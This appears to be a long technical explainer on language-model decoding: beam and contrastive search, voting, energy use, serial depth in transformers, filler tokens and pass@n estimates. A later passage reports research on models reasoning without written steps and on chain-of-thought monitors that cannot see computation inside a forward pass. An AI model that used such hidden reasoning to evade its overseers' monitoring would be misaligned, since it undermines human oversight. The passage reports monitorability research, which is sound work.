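Shi and colleagues also timed the methods on one GPU generating a single text at a time, which left much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Beam search and diverse beam search took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding, and diverse beam search was slightly slower than beam search. Contrastive search took 1.51 times as long as greedy decoding for 128 tokens and 2.00 times as long for 1,024.

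Su and colleagues, who introduced contrastive search, had compared its speed with that of beam search, also generating one text at a time. The two methods took nearly the same time up to a beam width or candidate pool of about 6, above which contrastive search was faster.

Model size could explain much of this disagreement. Su and colleagues used GPT-2 small, whose 117 million weights take up about 0.23 GB at 16 bits. A modern GPU reads that in well under a millisecond, so most of each step is probably overhead from the controlling program, which masks the time spent on the extra candidates. Llama 2 7B has about 13.5 GB of weights, so moving data takes most of the time.

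The key-value cache also adds to the data that must be moved. For a text of 1,000 tokens, Llama 2 7B needs about 0.52 GB of cache. If a simple program makes a fresh copy for each of five candidates at every step, it writes 2.6 GB and then reads it back, which moves almost 40 percent as much data as reading the weights. This extra traffic grows with the length of the text, which fits the rise from 1.51 to 2.00. A program that shared the cache among candidates would avoid most of it, so the higher figure may reflect the software more than the method. The ratio also depends on the beam width and the number of candidates, and a candidate pool larger than the beam would put contrastive search at a disadvantage.

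### Chat training and size narrow the differences

The decoding method mattered much less for models that Meta had further trained for chat. On GSM8K, the 7B chat model scored 24.8 percent with greedy decoding, 28.8 with beam search and 25.7 with contrastive search. On news articles, MAUVE scores rose after chat training from 40 to 58 with greedy decoding and from 41 to 71 with beam search.

To measure the spread, Shi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the 14 methods' scores by their average. The table gives the result in percent:

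| Parameters | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, chat | News, base | News, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.1 | 6.3 | 28.8 | 8.8 |
| 13 billion | 18.7 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| 70 billion | 11.9 | 2.3 | 16.0 | 6.0 |

The choice of method matters less for chat models, partly because they are more certain of the next token. With chat training, the average entropy of the 7B model's predictions fell from 1.05 to 0.27 on GSM8K and from 2.37 to 0.52 on news. When one token has nearly all the probability, every method picks it. Chat models also repeat themselves less, so methods that prevent repetition make less difference. Summaries were an exception, with about the same spread between methods before and after chat training.

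With the 70B chat model, beam search no longer helped on GSM8K. It scored 50.9 percent, against 51.9 for greedy decoding and 53.2 for contrastive search. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points on a test of this size, so the three are hard to tell apart. The trend suggests even smaller differences for today's larger models, but it may not hold for reasoning models, some of which get stuck repeating themselves with greedy decoding.

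Both search methods still improved factual accuracy slightly. When the 7B chat model wrote short biographies, 47.8 percent of its individual claims were correct with beam search, 46.1 percent with contrastive search and 44.7 percent with greedy decoding.

### Twenty samples and a vote

A single random sample usually did worse than beam search on GSM8K, but sampling makes majority voting possible. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of answers from 1 to 5, 10 and 20. With 20 answers, voting beat every deterministic method on both 7B models, except on the base model with Mirostat, a sampling method that aims for a fixed level of surprise.

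They then tuned the sampling settings for voting. Five of the six sampling methods reached 20.2 to 22.1 percent on the base model, where the best deterministic method had scored 17.7. On the chat model, all six reached 35.6 to 37.8 percent, compared with 28.8 for beam search. The best settings for voting were more random than those for a single answer. On the chat model, increasing the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the score from 34.0 to 36.9 percent. Voting benefits from varied attempts because they are less likely to produce the same wrong answer.

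However, generating twenty answers takes 2.5 times the arithmetic of a beam of width 8 and five times that of a beam of width 4, so the comparison doesn't give the methods equal computation.

### Small differences on medical text

Beam search also came out ahead in a more recent study, but only slightly. Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation*, compared 11 methods on five medical tasks with 100 examples each. They used four models for each text task and two for describing images. Beam search had the best average rank, followed by contrastive search and diverse beam search. The table shows scores out of 100 for the best model on each task:

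| Task (measure) | Greedy | Beam search | Contrastive search | Top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 44.22 | 43.79 | 44.28 | 43.92 |
| Summaries (ROUGE) | 22.52 | 23.74 | 23.05 | 21.62 |
| Question answering (ROUGE) | 38.39 | 41.97 | 38.45 | 31.37 |
| Dialogue (MAUVE) | 91.41 | 88.70 | 93.79 | 87.76 |
| Image captions (ROUGE) | 17.25 | 17.18 | 17.23 | 15.43 |

Beam search scored below greedy decoding on three of the five tasks. Across all tasks and models, it was significantly better than three sampling methods but not significantly better than greedy decoding. Within any single task, no two methods differed significantly. Deterministic methods as a group scored higher than sampling methods by a median of only 0.29 ROUGE points.

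Presacan and colleagues also conclude that slower methods tend to give better results. They report a Kendall's τ of 0.49 between time per token and ROUGE. τ is the share of pairs of methods in which the slower one scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. Eleven methods make 55 pairs, so the slower method scored higher in 41 and lower in 14.

The correlation doesn't show that the extra computation caused the improvement. The fastest methods included top-p and top-k sampling, which ran at a temperature of 1 and so could pick fairly improbable tokens. Greedy decoding needs no more computation than top-k sampling, yet it did better on all five tasks in the table. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the slower methods being less random, and reducing randomness takes no extra computation.

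How much decoding seems to matter also depends on the measure. Changing the method typically moved MAUVE by 16 percent of its average, ROUGE by 3 percent, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, by 0.2 percent. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, argue against ranking methods by any single measure. In their survey of papers on text generation, the share with no statistical test rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 62 percent in 2024, so many published rankings may reflect differences that chance could explain.

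### Energy for each correct answer

Nik, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *Energy-Conscious LLM Decoding*, measured how much electricity a GPU used with each method. They ran the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on one text at a time, with 100 problems from GSM8K and 500 sentences in each direction of translation. The table gives the best result for each method, with the total energy in watt-hours:

| Task | Greedy | Beam search | Contrastive search | Temperature sampling |
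|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82%, 13.51 Wh | 90%, 20.32 Wh | 85%, 21.53 Wh | 88%, 13.27 Wh |
| German to English (BLEU) | 41.1, 9.54 Wh | 42.7, 11.45 Wh | 41.0, 13.57 Wh | 41.0, 9.68 Wh |
| English to German (BLEU) | 26.7, 13.23 Wh | 29.9, 18.37 Wh | 26.9, 15.67 Wh | 26.7, 13.42 Wh |

On the math problems, beam search used 50 percent more energy than greedy decoding and solved eight more problems. Greedy decoding used 0.16 Wh for each correct answer, while beam search used 0.85 Wh for each additional one, about five times as much. Temperature sampling got six of those eight additional answers without using more energy.

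These differences are uncertain because the test had only 100 problems. A form of speculative decoding that should return the same text as greedy decoding solved 80 problems, while greedy decoding solved 82, so implementation details alone can shift the result by a couple of problems. The speculative method used the least energy of all the methods, at 10.63 Wh.

Wider beams rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra energy. Across the beam widths that Nik and colleagues tried on GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than 2 percent of its average, while for energy it was about 30 percent. Accuracy varied much more with the settings of contrastive search. With k = 5, the standard deviation across α values was 65 percent of average accuracy, so a bad setting could sharply reduce accuracy while still using extra energy.

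Contrastive search had the highest scores for describing program code in plain English, but it used almost twice as much energy as greedy decoding. For Python, it scored 1.16 on BLEU, which goes up to 100, compared with 0.86 for greedy decoding. At both scores, the descriptions shared almost no wording with the references, so the difference is little evidence that contrastive search wrote better descriptions.

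### Code in 2026

Beam search still helps with short programs, but not reliably with detailed instructions. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Intent†Coding*, used a beam width of 4 as a baseline for their own method on three base models of about 7 billion parameters. LiveCodeBench contains 880 problems from programming contests. CodeConstraints is their own test, in which a program must meet four simple requirements at once, such as returning a list of exactly 41 integers. The table gives the percentage of correct programs with greedy decoding and then with beam search:

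| Model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | CodeConstraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 31.1 → 34.2 | 6.8 → 6.6 | 31 → 18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 48.2 → 51.8 | 14.9 → 16.4 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.4 → 70.1 | 25.1 → 27.7 | 46 → 35 |

Beam search solved 5 to 16 more of HumanEval's 164 problems than greedy decoding did, but it made two of the three models much worse on CodeConstraints. A program can be very probable because it resembles common code, even if it ignores part of the request.

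Fang and colleagues' method corrects this by changing the score. It runs the model both with the request and with the request hidden, and the difference between the two sets of logits shows how the request affects each token. It then adds this difference to the original logits at several strengths and combines the results. With a beam width of 1, which takes two inputs per step, Qwen2.5-Coder met all the requirements 63 percent of the time, 17 points more than with greedy decoding. Widening the beam to 4 raised this only to 65 percent. Ordinary beam search with four inputs per step scored 11 points below greedy decoding.

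### Diverse beams as a source of attempts

Researchers studying reasoning have recently preferred sampling to diverse beam search for generating varied attempts for a vote or a verifier, though diverse beam search seems a natural choice. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, tested both diverse and stochastic beam search but left them out of the main comparison because, they argue, beam search inherently lacks diversity in free-form text. They also object to the computation that tree searches require. Beam search still has an advantage on short factual answers, where random samples often repeat each other exactly.

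One method makes sampling more varied by training a small network while the model writes several answers in parallel. The network learns to predict the model's last-layer representations from its first-layer ones. Its predictions are worse when the text differs from what the answers already contain, so the method uses the prediction error to favor tokens that lead in new directions. Because all the answers train the same network, each one pushes the others away from ideas it has already used.

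Zeng and colleagues measured how often at least one of 64 attempts solved an AIME problem. With Qwen3-8B, the method raised the rate from 70 to 80 percent on the 2024 problems and from 59 to 68 percent on the 2025 problems. But with eight attempts on the 2025 problems, the rate fell from 51 to 46 percent, so the variety helped only with more attempts. The method lowered throughput by about 4 percent when the server generated 16 answers to each of 32 prompts.

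### A larger model for the same computation

A user with computation to spare could run a larger model instead of a wider search. Shi and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, because they tested the same methods on three sizes of Llama 2. In the table, one unit is the arithmetic that the 7B model needs per token of the answer with greedy decoding:

| Chat model and method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
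|---|---|---|
| 7B, greedy | 1 | 24.8% |
| 7B, beam search, b = 4 or 8 | 4 or 8 | 28.8% |
| 7B, vote over 20 samples | 20 | 35.6–37.8% |
| 13B, greedy | 1.9 | 34.6% |
| 13B, beam search, b = 4 or 8 | 7.4 or 15 | 39.7% |
| 70B, greedy | 10 | 51.9% |

On this task, slower decoding did not score better than a larger model when both used the same amount of arithmetic. The 13B model with greedy decoding beat the 7B model with beam search by almost six points, using less than half the arithmetic. It also scored close to the vote over 20 samples, using about a tenth of the arithmetic. The 70B model scored at least 14 points higher than the vote with half the arithmetic.

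These figures leave out the prompt. With a prompt of P tokens and an answer of T tokens, beam search with a width of 4 on the 7B model needs 7 × (P + 4T) units of computation, and greedy decoding on the 13B model needs 13 × (P + T). The larger model needs less computation unless the prompt is more than 2.5 times as long as the answer. The chat models received no worked examples, so their prompts were short.

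For a single user, however, beam search on the 7B model adds less waiting time than switching to the 13B model. Beam search took at most 1.41 times as long, while the 13B model should take about 1.9 times as long per token because it has about 1.9 times as many weights to read. Beam search also improves the score less, by 4 points compared with almost 10 for the larger model.

The larger model also needs more memory, but storing its weights at lower precision largely removes this problem. Shi and colleagues tested the 13B chat model with 4-bit weights, which take up about 6.5 GB, while the 7B model's 16-bit weights take up 14 GB. With greedy decoding, the 4-bit model still solved 34.1 percent of the GSM8K problems.

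A larger model isn't always the better use of computation. On news articles, the 70B base model scored 42 on MAUVE with greedy decoding, hardly more than the 7B model's 40. Temperature sampling raised the 7B model's score to 95 without extra computation. On CodeConstraints, Qwen2.5-Coder models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 48 and 49 percent, using whichever of greedy decoding and beam search worked better. The 7B model reached 63 percent using Fang and colleagues' scoring with two inputs per step, which takes less than half the arithmetic that the 32B model needs for greedy decoding.

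### The overhead in months of falling prices

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls quickly as models, software and hardware improve. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that it has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the time it takes for prices to offset an overhead of m times is:

months = 12 × ln m / ln 13

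The decline would offset a fourfold overhead, such as the arithmetic of a beam of width 4, in about six and a half months. Contrastive search doubles the time per token, which would take a little over three months to offset if cost rises in proportion to that time. The 50 percent more energy that beam search used on GSM8K would take about two months, and twenty samples per question would take 14.

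Falling prices leave the relative overhead of beam search unchanged. If greedy decoding becomes 13 times cheaper, so does a beam search that needs four times as much computation. The comparison is useful mainly to someone who needs a fixed level of quality and can wait for a cheaper model to reach it. Someone who already uses the best model available can't switch to a larger one, so a search or a vote may be their only way to get a better answer now.

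## What one forward pass can compute

A forward pass produces one next-token distribution, so any answer longer than one token takes multiple passes and a decoding method. Beam search and contrastive search run the model on more tokens than greedy decoding does, but they process the extra tokens in parallel. This provides more candidates to choose from without adding the sequential steps that some problems need.

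### Breadth and serial depth

The layers of a transformer run in sequence because each one works on the output of the layer before it. The number of layers that must run one after another is the serial depth of the computation. If a model with 32 layers answers in one token, the serial depth is 32. If it writes 200 tokens, each pass after the first starts from a token that the previous pass helped to choose, so the serial depth is 200 × 32 = 6,400.

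| Procedure | Tokens processed after the prompt | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, 1 token | 1 | 32 |
| Greedy decoding, 200 tokens | 200 | 6,400 |
| Beam search, b = 4, 200 tokens | 800 | 6,400 |
| Contrastive search, k = 5, 200 tokens | 1,000 | 6,432 |
| Vote over 20 answers of 200 tokens | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Beam search with a beam of four takes about four times as much arithmetic as generating a single sequence, but the serial depth is the same. Contrastive search adds one forward pass for the whole text, because it also has to run the model on the candidates for the last token.

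The chain grows only because the program feeds each chosen token back into the first layer. The key-value cache can't do this because it passes results only to higher layers. Layer 10 can read what layer 9 computed for earlier tokens, but not the reverse, and no layer can read the output of layer 32, the last one. In an ordinary transformer, the chosen token is therefore the only route from the last layer back to the first. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a last-layer vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits.

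### What theory proves about a fixed number of layers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one pass. These are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits use simple gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the length of the input. A longer input can therefore use more gates in parallel, but the number of sequential steps stays fixed.

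Tracking a ball under five cups as they are swapped is probably outside TC⁰. The input is a list of swaps, such as "first and fourth, second and fifth", and the answer is the ball's final position. If TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length. The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, because each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap.

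Merrill and Sabharwal analyzed such written steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). What the steps add depends on how their number grows with the length of the input:

- If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once. The cup game is one of these.
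- If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit. The 2022 proof also assumes that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which rules out packing a whole computation into one very precise number. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit while allowing far more precision than any practical machine could use, so the limit does not depend on precision being that low. The stronger results on written steps also require small changes to how a standard transformer normalizes its vectors.

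The limit also matters little for problems of ordinary size. In the cup game, a network could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 128 swaps. If each layer could carry out one round, 32 layers would handle 2³² swaps, or more than four billion, which is more than any real prompt contains. A network that followed the ball one swap per layer would get through only 32. So if a model fails on a list of 100 swaps, the theorem can't explain it. The theorem concerns what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not have found a setting that uses the parallel method. In a 2025 paper that *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) cites, Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers can solve the cup game at every length if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

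Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. A machine can process all the tokens of a text at once, but a computation can run this way only if it needs few steps in a row. They expect similar limits for any design that developers can train at a massive scale.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested how much models can do without written steps by having them answer fairly easy competition math problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of the problems, and 51 percent when the prompt also contained filler tokens, such as numbers counting up from 1, that gave no information about the problem. Repeating the problem many times had about the same effect.

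A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog explains how meaningless filler text can help. The network computes vectors for the filler tokens too, and these can hold partial results about the problem because each filler token can attend to everything before it. The answer token then attends to the filler tokens and uses those results. Repeating the question has the added advantage that every word of the second copy can attend to the whole problem, whereas the early words of the first copy can't attend to the later ones.

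Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add serial depth. Because they are fixed in advance, no result from the last layer goes back to the first, and the longest chain of dependent steps still equals the number of layers. The model can combine what it computed at the filler tokens when it produces the answer token. In beam search, it processes each candidate text separately, and the program only ranks them.

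Older models couldn't use this extra room. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the benefit is large. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives these changes from a starting accuracy of 77.1 percent on competition math:

| Filler tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 |
| 50 | +6.5 |
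| 100 | +9.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 |

The gain levels off at about 500 tokens, which suggests that breadth partly limited the model up to that point and that something else limits it beyond. Filler helped much less on graduate-level science questions. On 106 numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

### Measuring ability in minutes of human work

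*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, extended Greenblatt's work to 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 sets of tasks. They prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they fitted a curve to its success rate against the time a person needs for the task. They call the human time at which the model's success rate is 50% its time horizon. They used measured human times for some tasks and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for others.

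Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. This horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95 percent confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). An earlier study had found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models may write out their reasoning. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most progress since then has come from written reasoning. The three-minute figure isn't a pure measure of reasoning, because some of their tasks test recall of facts. It is also a lower bound, because reasoning models may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once.

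Their trend predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra probably passed that in September 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 39 | 77 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

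*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate depends heavily on a modeling choice. Astra got at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so there were too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The raw data gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. The same calculation gives 1.5 minutes for a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. Astra also received a different prompt from the earlier models, which may have been better at getting immediate answers. The scores in the table are stronger evidence than the horizon, and they show a large but uneven improvement.

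The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a similar jump on math. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, Astra solved, without writing any working, problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only managed problems that take those students about 6 minutes at most. The institute studies this because developers often check an AI agent by reading its written reasoning, which doesn't show what the model works out inside a pass. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

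### Counting steps instead of minutes

Minutes of human work are a poor guide to serial depth, because a long problem may consist of many small parts that a network can do at the same time. Subramani tested depth more directly with questions in which each fact is needed to look up the next. One of them asks for a chemical element. To find it, you have to know which inventor Belgrade's airport honors, count the letters in the surname and take the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with a description that must be worked out first. The models had to answer with their very first token:

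| Where the question starts | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The city where Einstein was born | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani wrote the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. The models answered each question 20 or 50 times, so the differences between neighboring rows are uncertain, but the overall decline is clear. A person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra can therefore fail a two-minute problem that is one long chain, even if it can solve a half-hour problem without such a chain.

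### Better pretraining and looped layers

Researchers disagree about why Astra does so much better than earlier models. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, quoted by Gizmodo, said that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor because models are more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes". Subramani finds this unconvincing because a model would need some specific mechanism to do more steps inside a pass.

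A study that Korbak co-wrote supports both sides. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text better, as measured by perplexity, and that some architectural changes also help. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also collects evidence that text prediction and reasoning without written steps improve together. This link makes sense because people often write down a result without the working. A model that can do some of the working inside one pass will predict the result better, so pretraining rewards learning to do this.

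A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If a model runs its 32 layers four times, it applies 128 layers in sequence for each token. Astra reportedly works this way, though Raschka treats the reports as rumors. Subramani suggests two reasons why loops might help even if they at most double the depth. First, the model can't retrieve a fact stored in an early layer once the computation has moved past that layer, and a loop gives it another chance. Second, a loop passes on whole vectors instead of one token.

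Direct evidence is scarce. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found only one family of open models, Ouro, that reasons well and lets researchers vary the number of loops. Looping a fixed number of times doesn't remove the theoretical limit, because the serial depth of a pass is still fixed and the model stays within TC⁰.

### Which failures a search can repair

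Searching over candidates can fix a failure if the model already gives a good text a fairly high probability but greedy decoding misses it, as with "old town" in the toy model.

A wider search doesn't help when the network hasn't done the steps needed to reach the answer. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, A, B, C or D, a beam of four can hold all four options. But it ranks them by probabilities from the same forward pass, so it returns the same option as greedy decoding. Contrastive search runs an extra pass on each candidate, but that pass doesn't check the answer either.

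A verifier is different because it starts work after the candidate exists. A 32-layer verifier adds 32 layers to the chain, and it can do more if it writes out its own reasoning. This helps most with problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Checking a completed sudoku takes one look at each row, column and box, while filling it in may take a long series of deductions. But the verifier can only choose among the candidates it gets. One of Subramani's prompts was a short coded message to decipher, and Astra got it wrong in all 20 attempts, so a verifier would have had no correct answer to pick.

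Such problems need more steps in sequence, which usually means letting the model write out its reasoning. Beam search can work against this because it favors short texts. If a wrong answer with no working has a probability of 0.05, and each of the 200 tokens in a correct solution has a probability of 0.95, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.000035. A wide enough beam with no length correction then returns the wrong answer. This reduces the serial depth of the computation from thousands of layers to a few dozen.

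Written steps help only if each one moves the work forward. A reasoning model stuck in a loop runs as many layers in sequence as one that is making progress. If the decoding method causes the loop, as in Pipis and colleagues' graph task, choosing a different token can get the model out of it. But a repetition penalty may change only the wording when the model keeps rephrasing the same failed idea.

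## What one answer shows about a model's ability

A wrong answer doesn't always mean a model can't answer a question, because the same model might get it right on another attempt. A correct answer can also be luck. Researchers therefore use several scores, which can differ widely for the same model on the same questions.

### Four scores for the same model

Greedy decoding gives one answer per question, so the simplest score is the share that are correct. Average accuracy is the chance that a randomly sampled answer is correct. Accuracy after selection counts only the answer that a vote, a trained scorer or a person picks from several samples. The most lenient score, pass@n (pass@k in most papers), is the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct, even if no one can tell which one.

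Suppose a test has four questions. The correct answer to B is the model's most common answer, but on C and D a wrong answer is more common:

| Question | Greedy answer | One sample correct | Vote over very many samples | At least one of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 90% | right | 100% |
| B | wrong | 40% | right | over 99.9% |
| C | wrong | 30% | wrong | 99.9% |
| D | wrong | 5% | wrong | 64% |
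| Score | 25% | 41% | 50% | 91% |

The model is the same in every column. The scores differ because they answer different questions about it.

### How to calculate pass@n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For question D, which the model answers correctly in 5 percent of attempts, this gives a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance is 99.4 percent.

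In practice, no one knows p. Researchers generate N answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of n answers from the N would include a correct one:

pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers out of N. With 5 correct answers out of 100, the estimate for 20 attempts is 68 percent. The simpler formula, using the observed rate of 5 percent, gives 64 percent. Its estimates are too low on average, because a count that is too low by chance lowers the estimate more than a count that is too high by the same amount raises it.

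A test's pass@20 is the chance that at least one of 20 attempts at a question is correct, averaged over all the questions, and it can't be calculated from average accuracy alone. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50 percent and a pass@20 of 50 percent. A model that solves every question half the time has the same average accuracy but a pass@20 of almost 100 percent. The attempts must be random, because repeating greedy decoding or beam search gives the same answer each time.

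### Repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated sampling could take the models of the time. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem, or 250 for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs and other issues from real software projects:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% |
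| Pythia 160M | MATH problems | 0.27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% |

At the time, the best single-attempt system solved 43 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite. At the prices Brown and colleagues list, 250 attempts at each of the 300 issues would have cost about $540 with the DeepSeek model. One attempt at each issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24 percent. Five attempts at each with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 and solved 29.6 percent, so a few attempts with a cheap model could be better value.

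A developer can benefit from the 56 percent success rate only if tests can identify the successful repairs. Without a test for the bug, the developer would have to find a correct repair among 250 candidates. Even the benchmark's own tests gave inconsistent results for 11.3 percent of the issues when run repeatedly on the same code.

Math problems with a written answer have no such check, and on these pass@n was far higher than usable accuracy. Llama 3 8B reached the correct final answer at least once in 100 attempts on 82.9 percent of 128 MATH problems, and at least once in 10,000 attempts on 98.4 percent. Brown and colleagues then chose among the answers by majority vote, with a trained scorer, and with a combination of the two. The accuracy of the method that gained most from the additional attempts rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Nearly all the new correct answers were too rare to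 win a vote, and the scorer didn't select them.

Guessing also scores better when n is high. On a multiple-choice test with four options, picking at random gives a pass@10 of 94 percent. Many math problems have small whole numbers as answers, which may help explain how Pythia 160M, a tiny model, reached 57 percent. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code, but a working program is also much harder to guess than a number.

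To see whether larger models were guessing, the researchers read 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama 3 8B to correct answers on GSM8K, and found that more than 90 percent were sound. Only 15 of the chains came from problems that the model solved at most 10 percent of the time, so the check provides the least evidence about these problems, where guessing matters most.

### Branching at the first token

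Greedy decoding sometimes produces a much better answer when only the first token is changed. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) asked base models questions without telling them to show their work. They took the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one with greedy decoding.

One problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses when each costs $5 but every second one costs 60 percent of that. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2 gave the wrong answer, "$60.00". The path from the tenth token began "We can calculate", included the discount calculation and gave the correct total, $64.

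To choose among the ten paths, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in the final answer. At each token of the answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most probable token from that of the most probable one, and they averaged the differences. The greedy answer of $60 scored 0.029 and the worked answer of $64 scored 0.994. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved:

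| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over 10 samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| One answer, with a prompt that asks for reasoning | 17.5 | 75.1 |

With Mistral 7B, beam search with a width of 10 solved only 6.7 percent of the problems, fewer than greedy decoding, because beam search favors short texts and therefore immediate answers. Choosing among the ten branches by confidence in the answer, rather than by the probability of the whole path, raised PaLM 2's score on the first 100 problems from 37 to 72 percent.

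Most of the paths selected for high confidence contained written reasoning, which lets the model do more sequential computation than an immediate answer does. The greedy score therefore reflected the model's tendency to answer immediately as much as its skill at arithmetic. For PaLM 2, prompting for reasoning worked better than exploring ten branches and needed only one answer, so a low score can come from the prompt as well as the decoding method.

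Branching couldn't supply skills that the models lacked. It raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 70 to 94 percent when the model had to track a coin through two possible flips, but only from 48 to 55 percent with four. Wang and Zhou found that correct paths became hard to find once a problem needed three or more steps. Mistral 7B also gained less from branching after it was trained on instructions, 7 points instead of 15. This fits the finding that the choice of decoding method matters less for chat models, which are more likely to show their reasoning without help.

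### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how base models sample, without using a reasoning prompt, a verifier or further training. They drew whole texts in proportion to each text's probability raised to a power α, which makes probable texts even more probable. An α of 4 worked best for reasoning.

Raising the probabilities of complete texts to a power is different from lowering the temperature. In the original toy model, raising the probability of each complete text to the fourth power and rescaling increases the chance of "old town" from 40.5 to 87 percent. A temperature of 0.25 also applies a fourth power, but to each token separately, and it lowers the chance to 31 percent.

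A program can't list all the texts of a real model, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and write a new version from there to the end of the block.
3. Replace the old version with probability min(1, r), and otherwise keep it.
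4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 for the next block.

The ratio r in step 3 is:

r = [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]

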